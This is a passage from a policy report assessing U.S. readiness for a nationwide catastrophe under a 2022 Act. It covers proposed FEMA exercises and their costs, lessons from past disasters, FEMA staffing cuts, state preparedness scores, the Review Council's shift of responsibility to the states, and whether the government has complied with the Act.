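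None of this work tests relief for civilians. FEMA could do so by adapting RAND's scenario of AI-controlled robots and utilities. Relief workers would receive a mix of genuine and forged orders, some written by AI, and evaluators would record how many forged orders the workers obeyed and how long they took to confirm the genuine ones. The exercise would be inexpensive and would test a problem that ordinary disaster exercises rarely include.

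### A convincing test of the five assumptions

A convincing exercise would impose the Act's assumptions on the participants instead of merely describing them:

- **Infrastructure has failed at several levels.** Waterworks in several states try the three-day generator test described earlier, with safeguards to protect their customers.
- **Transportation, communications, energy, health care and water are all affected.** Relief teams move real food and fuel without phones, internet or electronic payments. A day's grain ration for a city of 330,000 fills only ten trucks, so a week's worth needs 70 truckloads.
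- **State and local governments are barely working.** Organizers remove most state and local officials from play without warning, and federal staff have to find out for themselves what people need.
- **Needs already exceed what those governments can handle.** Play begins with too few supplies for everyone, and organizers refuse any request for goods that don't physically exist.
- **The military can't help much.** Nobody may use military aircraft, engineers or hospitals, or count on the National Guard.

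Before an exercise, FEMA should set passing marks based on what people receive. Evaluators could measure liters of water per person, hours until the first delivery, and the share of dialysis patients who would have been treated. An outside body should choose the scenario from the stress tests, keep the date secret, and publish the results, except for details that would help an attacker.

The table gives a rough cost for an exercise with the same length and number of participants as Cobalt Magnet, using illustrative unit prices.

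| Part of the test | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests | 10 analysts for a year at $250,000 each | $2.5 million |
| Waterworks trials | 50 sites at $100,000 each | $5 million |
| Moving food and fuel | 100 trucks for 5 days at $2,000 a day each | $1 million |
| Full-scale exercise | 3,000 people for 7 days at $1,000 a day each | $21 million |
| Red team and independent evaluators | 40 people for six months at $250,000 a year each | $5 million |
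| Household trial | 2,000 volunteer households at $500 each | $1 million |
| **Total** | | **$35.5 million** |

The household trial is the weekend without water or power suggested earlier, with help available if anyone got into trouble. If every price were twice the estimate, the total would be $71 million. That is a lot for one exercise but only about 7 percent of the cost of the $1 billion relief program, and the test could reveal problems with such a program before the government paid for all of it. Most of the cost is staff time in the full-scale exercise. If Congress wouldn't pay for that, FEMA could run everything else for about $15 million and still learn which parts of the strategy were most likely to fail.

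Even this test would leave out the hardest conditions. It would involve a few states for a week, whereas the Act's strategy may have to work across the whole country for months. Organizers also can't deprive people of food, though they can make phones, governors and helicopters unavailable.

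## The record of real disasters, audits and compliance with the law

In real disasters, the federal government has brought a great deal of help to damaged regions, though often days or weeks late. In almost every case, that help came from parts of the country that the disaster had not touched. Since 2025 the government has cut FEMA's staff and asked the states to do more. The strategy that Congress ordered for a much worse disaster does not appear to be public, almost four years after the 2022 Act became law.

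### Katrina, Maria and COVID-19

Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana on 29 August 2005. Buses for the people stranded in the New Orleans Superdome began arriving in large numbers only on 1 September. About 20,000 people at the city's convention center waited until 2 September for a substantial delivery of food and water. The National Hurricane Center now puts the death toll at 1,392, down from the 1,833 that officials used for many years.

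The main failure in the response to Hurricane Katrina was in organization. The country had plenty of food, water and buses, and it sent more than 70,000 soldiers and National Guard members to the Gulf Coast. Texas took in over 200,000 evacuees. But federal agencies worked at cross purposes because leadership roles were unclear, GAO recalled in a December 2025 review of state and local disaster response. Officials did not know who should receive requests for help, or what would arrive and when.

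Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, two weeks after Hurricane Irma. FEMA had already sent out more than 80 percent of its warehouse stock on the island in response to Irma. The DHS inspector general later found that FEMA had lost track of 38 percent of its shipments to Puerto Rico, and that the supplies it did deliver took an average of 69 days to reach their final destinations. The last customers got their electricity back after about 11 months.

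Puerto Rico's government first counted 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria. It later accepted an estimate of 2,975 from researchers at George Washington University, who compared deaths in the six months after the storm with the number expected in normal times. The difference matters for relief planning, since a count of deaths from drowning and collapsed buildings leaves out many of the people who die because a clinic has no power or an ambulance can't reach them.

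A shortage of experienced staff also hampered recovery. According to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026), one Puerto Rican municipality's contact at FEMA changed at least six times. In *Disaster Assistance*, GAO testimony to Congress, Currie (2025) described a water treatment plant on the island whose cost had risen 42 percent above the original estimate.

COVID-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans. The first test kits that the CDC sent to state laboratories in February 2020 gave unreliable results, and the agency took several weeks to fix the kits. The national stockpile held roughly 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks that HHS thought a severe pandemic would require in a year. Every state was short of supplies at the same time, and some bid against one another for them.

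The table compares these disasters, and Hurricane Helene in 2024, with the conditions that the Act tells planners to assume.

| | Infrastructure down | State and local government | Help from other states | Military help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina, 2005 | Across New Orleans and much of the Gulf Coast | Some local governments barely working | Large | Large |
| Maria, 2017 | Across the whole island | Badly impaired | Large but slow | Large |
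| COVID-19, 2020 | No | Working but overstretched | Little | Substantial |
| Helene, 2024 | In parts of six states | Some small counties overwhelmed | Large | Substantial |
| The 2022 Act | At multiple levels | Equally affected or largely inoperable | Little | Little |

Each condition except the last has occurred in at least one of these disasters, but no disaster has combined them all. COVID-19 is the best evidence of what happens when every state needs help at once, but trucks, phones and power stations kept working during the pandemic. Maria is the best evidence of what happens in a long infrastructure failure, but ships and aircraft could still bring supplies from an undamaged mainland. None of these disasters shows how civilian agencies would manage without the military.

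### The disasters of 2024 to 2026

Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the Southeast within two weeks of each other in 2024 and killed more than 200 people. FEMA deployed 13,500 employees, the most in its history, and some were not fully trained. GAO reports that by November, only 4 percent of FEMA's disaster workforce was available to deploy. For Helene alone, FEMA issued 1,017 work orders to other federal agencies.

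Asheville, North Carolina, a city of fewer than 100,000 people, went without safe drinking water for nearly two months, even though the Army Corps of Engineers and the Environmental Protection Agency helped to restore it. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. A national blackout could damage thousands of them, and no expert team could visit more than a few.

In January 2025, wildfires around Los Angeles killed 29 people. California asked for direct federal help with clearing debris, which it had not done since 2017. According to GAO, the fires had affected over 13,000 properties and the state was already running five other cleanups. A strong state can evidently do work that FEMA does elsewhere, until it has too many disasters at once.

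Floods in Texas that July killed more than 130 people. Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'* (2026) reports that federal spending restrictions delayed FEMA's search-and-rescue teams for more than 72 hours. Survivors who called FEMA often waited a long time or got no answer. Common Dreams blames lapsed call-center contracts. FEMA officials, however, told GAO that they had halved their extra call-center support earlier that year, after demand fell.

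Parts of the same area flooded again in July 2026. FEMA refused aid to individual households, and more than six weeks passed before the governor could announce that FEMA would help some local governments, according to Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won't help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026). A local charity gave about $1.3 million to 947 households, or roughly $1,400 each, which would cover a few weeks in a motel but not the rebuilding of a house.

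Federal approval of aid requests has also become harder to predict. Wyoming Public Media's *Colorado extreme weather survivor urges new Congress to act* (2026) cites Politico figures showing that, in the first year of his second term, President Trump approved 23 percent of requests from states with Democratic leadership and 89 percent of those from states with a Republican governor and two Republican senators. These percentages do not prove favoritism, since some requests are stronger than others. But a gap this wide makes it risky for any state to rely on federal aid in its plans.

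### What a regional disaster can show about a national one

A failure in a regional disaster is strong evidence that the same thing would go wrong in a national one. If FEMA loses track of supplies when it has working ports, military aircraft and 49 undamaged states to draw on, it will probably lose track of more without them. Success in a regional disaster is much weaker evidence that a national response would succeed, because the outside help may have caused it.

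A rough calculation shows how much depends on that help. If Helene and Milton left 10 million people in need of federal assistance, FEMA's record deployment provided one employee for every 740 of them. The same ratio for all 340 million Americans would require about 460,000 employees, 22 times as many as FEMA had in April 2026. The number of people in need is uncertain, but even if it were 40 million, FEMA would need more than five times its workforce to match the resulting ratio nationwide.

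Some findings from regional disasters do apply to larger ones. Engineers can measure how often generators fail, doctors can count deaths among people who lose medical care, and relief workers can record how long it takes to unload a truck in a damaged town. Planners can use these figures in the stress tests described earlier, but assume that no crews or aircraft arrive from other regions. They can't learn from a hurricane how people would behave if they knew that no outside help was coming.

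### FEMA's smaller workforce

FEMA employed about 25,100 people on average in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. During that year 4,321 left, 55 percent more than in the year before. Another 2,545 left by mid-May 2026, while FEMA hired 134. Some of those who left took offers to resign or retire early, and others lost their jobs when FEMA dismissed probationary employees or let contracts expire. FEMA lost 58 senior executives in just under a year, compared with about 13 a year previously. It normally has 95 to 100.

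GAO found that DHS and FEMA made these cuts without analyzing what staff FEMA needed. According to court filings, FEMA's own offices studied their needs for 2026 and recommended keeping about 23,000 people. The plan FEMA submitted to DHS in December 2025 proposed 11,383. GAO found no sign that anyone had based the lower number on an analysis of FEMA's work.

FEMA also withdrew its strategic plan in May 2025 and had not replaced it by July 2026. Officials were waiting for recommendations from a council that President Trump had appointed to review the agency, and told GAO that they were "wandering around in the dark". DHS agreed that FEMA needed a new strategic plan and a proper analysis of its workforce, but said the work would not start until FEMA had a confirmed administrator. That condition was met in August, when Cameron Hamilton took the job.

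FEMA's leaders were more confident. In CBS News' *Top FEMA official Bob Fenton says "we're ready for hurricane season"* (2026), Fenton, then acting administrator, said just over 30 percent of the disaster workforce was available, within the normal range of 30 to 40 percent. GAO's August report put the available share at 17 percent at the start of the 2024 hurricane season and 15 percent in 2025, although GAO had earlier put the 2025 figure at 12 percent.

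This improvement holds even allowing for the smaller workforce. If the disaster staff shrank by a sixth, as FEMA as a whole did, 30 percent of the new total would equal 25 percent of the old one. But the figure covers only how many people are free, not their experience, and officials at headquarters and in seven of FEMA's ten regions told GAO that they had lost leaders and institutional knowledge. FEMA also expected less backup from other federal agencies, with about 240 volunteers for the 2026 season, down from 600 the year before.

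Much of FEMA's remaining staff is still working on old disasters. On 2 June 2026, the agency had 1,079 open disaster declarations. Its 2024 National Preparedness Report put the peak at 1,016, in 2022. This backlog is one of the better arguments for having FEMA take on fewer small disasters.

### How ready are the states?

FEMA requires an annual self-assessment from states that receive certain grants. Each state picks the hazards it considers most serious, sets targets for dealing with them, and estimates how much of each target it could meet. A state might aim to clean up 1,000 chemical spills within a week and report that it could manage 600, for a score of 60 percent.

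GAO examined the 2024 assessments of ten states that had recently suffered major disasters, including California, Florida, Texas and North Carolina. The states reported that they could fully meet between 12 and 90 percent of their response targets, with a median of 29 percent. Seven of the ten reported 40 percent or less. The table shows how close the states came to meeting the targets that match the basic needs in the Act. In every row, at least one state reported 100 percent.

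| Basic need in the Act | State target | Lowest score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water | Providing food and water to people | 0% | 70% |
| Water | Restoring water service | 7% | 90% |
| Shelter | Providing emergency shelter | 0% | 61% |
| Basic communications | Restoring communication service | 0% | 91% |
| Basic sanitation | Restoring wastewater service | 10% | 92% |
| Health services | Triage and medical treatment | 30% | 91% |
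| Public safety | Security and law enforcement | 4% | 80% |

These scores help identify a state's weak points but are a poor way to compare states. A state with modest targets can score 100 percent and still be less prepared than one that set ambitious targets and scored 60. Nobody outside the state checks the estimates, and the ten states may not be typical of the other forty. Even a perfect score is little evidence of readiness for a nuclear war unless the state chose one as its test case.

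Federal money pays many of the people behind these scores. Six of the states told GAO that FEMA grants paid for between 42 and 74 percent of their emergency management staff. ProPublica's *What Emergency Managers Say They Need More Than Ever* cites a July 2025 survey in which more than half of 1,689 local agencies had one permanent full-time employee or none, so a single illness could leave a county with nobody to run the response.

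FEMA combines the self-assessments in its annual National Preparedness Report. The 2024 edition, which FEMA (2025) released on 14 January 2025, seems to be the latest public one, and its data end in December 2023. According to American Rifleman, communities reached on average only 59 percent of their targets for mass care, which covers food, shelter and temporary housing. Communities in the Pacific Northwest and Alaska reported that their capacity to shelter and relocate people had fallen by about 30 percent in one year.

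The report identifies continuing weaknesses in mass care, public warnings, infrastructure and cybersecurity. All four would be critical under the Act's assumptions. But FEMA did not collect information from the owners of critical infrastructure, most of which are companies, so the report has a large gap where the Act expects the worst damage. The report also warns that attackers could use AI to feed false data to a sensor and shut down a system that depends on it, but FEMA has no measure of how well utilities could cope with such an attack.

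### The plan to give states the lead

The FEMA Review Council approved its final report on 7 May 2026. The council argued that too many missions had drawn FEMA away from its central task and made the country too dependent on federal help, according to CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* (2026). KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026) reports ten main recommendations and more than 150 related actions.

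The council would raise the damage thresholds for a major disaster declaration to account for inflation, making it harder for states to qualify. FEMA now repays states for repairs after inspecting individual sites. States would instead get a lump sum based on the type of hazard and the number of people affected, with a first payment within 30 days. Survivors whose homes were uninhabitable would get a single payment. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that many of the changes would probably need new laws, and that the council wanted to phase them in over two to three years.

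Hamilton has pressed the same message, telling state emergency managers in October 2026 that every state must have "the appropriate financial reserves" to start recovering without waiting for a federal declaration. Common Dreams reports that Hamilton hoped for a future with fewer declared disasters because states would be so capable. A separate 6 October memo to Hamilton proposed closing several offices that work on resilience and planning, according to UA.News' *Trump administration considers reducing FEMA centralization*, which cites The Hill. It is unclear whether FEMA will carry out the proposal.

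### The arguments over shifting responsibility

Supporters of the change have a reasonable case. A state that expects the federal government to pay has less reason to save money, enforce building codes or train its own staff. Texas planned to spend $1.9 billion on emergency response in 2027, with only 2 percent coming from state funds, according to Texas Public Radio. GAO and FEMA have both concluded that the damage thresholds for federal aid are too low, and as early as 2012 GAO recommended raising them in steps. California's record with debris removal shows that a state can build substantial capacity of its own. If FEMA handled fewer small disasters, it could keep more staff ready for very large ones.

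The strongest objections concern timing and money. State officials told GAO that they would need time to pass laws, raise funds and set up programs. In 2024, only 16 states had a program to help individual survivors, and 27 had one to repair public facilities. A FEMA report from October 2026, quoted by Common Dreams, describes state disaster agencies as typically understaffed, underfunded and heavily dependent on federal aid. *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026) reported in September that states did not know what federal support they could count on, which makes it hard to budget for its absence.

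Critics also dispute how much support the plan has. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FEMA Review Council Report, Like President Trump, Is Out of Touch* argues that the council misrepresented its own survey, in which respondents favored a strong FEMA that supports the states. The Congressional Research Service cites an outside group's analysis of the 11,700 public comments, which found that most supported reforming FEMA while keeping its capacity.

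Reserving FEMA for catastrophes would also give its staff less practice, because they could wait years between deployments. Small disasters give them practice in moving supplies, working with governors and finding missing paperwork. FEMA's weak response to Hurricane Andrew, when much of the agency was busy with civil defense, suggests that this lack of practice could matter in a catastrophe.

### Stronger states in a catastrophe

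A policy that relies on states to lead is weakest when state governments barely function, which is the case Congress had in mind. FEMA's regional officials made a milder version of this point when they told GAO that some catastrophes will always require federal support, even in the best-equipped states.

Better-prepared states would still help. A national disaster would not damage all fifty equally, and fifty separate stocks of food, fuel and medicine are harder to destroy than one. Local supplies also don't have to be moved as far. Trained county staff could keep working after they lost contact with the state capital.

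What states build matters more than how much they spend. Hamilton emphasized financial reserves, which are valuable after a flood, when a state can hire contractors from elsewhere. Reserves would help much less if banks, phones and roads had failed. A state that spent the same sum on generators, water treatment supplies and radios would be better prepared for both kinds of disaster. The council's lump-sum payments would also help less in such a failure, because someone in the state has to receive the money and find something to buy.

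The division of labor also works only if FEMA prepares for catastrophes. The council's proposals include standards for catastrophic planning and exercises, according to *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026), a summary from NSDA, an association of local special-purpose districts. FEMA could use these standards to carry out the Act. So far, the government has cut staff and refused aid faster than it has built anything to replace them. If that continues, the states could be unready when a catastrophe happens, and FEMA could be too small to take their place.

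### Has the government obeyed the Act?

The public record as of early December 2026 shows only one of the Act's main products, the assessment that RAND wrote.

| Duty | When due | What is public | State of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment report to Congress | 23 December 2023 | RAND's 2024 assessment | Late and incomplete |
| Strategy annex to each operational plan | No deadline | Nothing found | Not published, and possibly not written |
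| Exercise of the strategy | One year after the annex | Nothing found | Not due unless the annex exists |
| After-action report to Congress | One year after the exercise | Nothing found | Not due unless the exercise has taken place |
| Recommendations on gaps and new powers | No deadline | Nothing found | Unknown |
| Second assessment report | 2033 | None expected yet | Not yet due |

RAND's assessment came out about ten months late. It lacks the cumulative 30-year estimate and the comprehensive list of threats that the Act requires, though the Secretary of Homeland Security may have sent these to the congressional committees in unpublished material.

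Compliance with the annex requirement is harder to judge. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to add the annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. FEMA lists four such plans, for prevention, protection, mitigation, and response and recovery, so adding an annex only to the response and recovery plan would not be enough. The annexes FEMA names for that plan each cover one kind of incident, such as a power outage or an oil spill. None is a general strategy for keeping civilians alive when the states and the military can't help.

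Soon after the Act passed, FEMA had a convenient opportunity to add an annex under it. According to Domestic Preparedness, the agency had merged its separate response and recovery plans, cutting nearly 470 pages of repetition, and was preparing new biological and nuclear annexes for 2023. Domestic Preparedness describes no planned annex under the Act.

Officials could have written the strategy and kept it secret. The Act doesn't require them to publish it, and FEMA withholds some plans because they contain sensitive information. A plan for surviving without the military might well be one of them. But FEMA withholds only the contents of restricted plans and still lists their titles, marked with an asterisk, so a restricted annex would probably have appeared on the list. The available copy dates from April 2024, so the annex could have been added since.

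A later addition is less likely because FEMA has had no strategic plan since May 2025, postponed revisions to its deployment guides, and delayed other planning until the council reported. The most likely explanation is that nobody has finished the annex, but the evidence is indirect.

No public document identifies any exercise as the one the Act requires. The national cyberattack exercise now under way could cover some of the same subjects, but it can't test the Act's strategy if that strategy does not exist.

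If the Secretary added a secret annex before December 2025, the one-year deadline for the exercise has already passed.

Congress could settle the question by asking the Secretary for the dates of the annex and any exercise. Disclosing those dates would not help an enemy. GAO could also audit the whole chain of duties and check a restricted annex without publishing it. But the strategy can't remain entirely secret, because the law requires it to include public information campaigns. Governors, utilities and charities would also need to know their roles before the phones stopped working.
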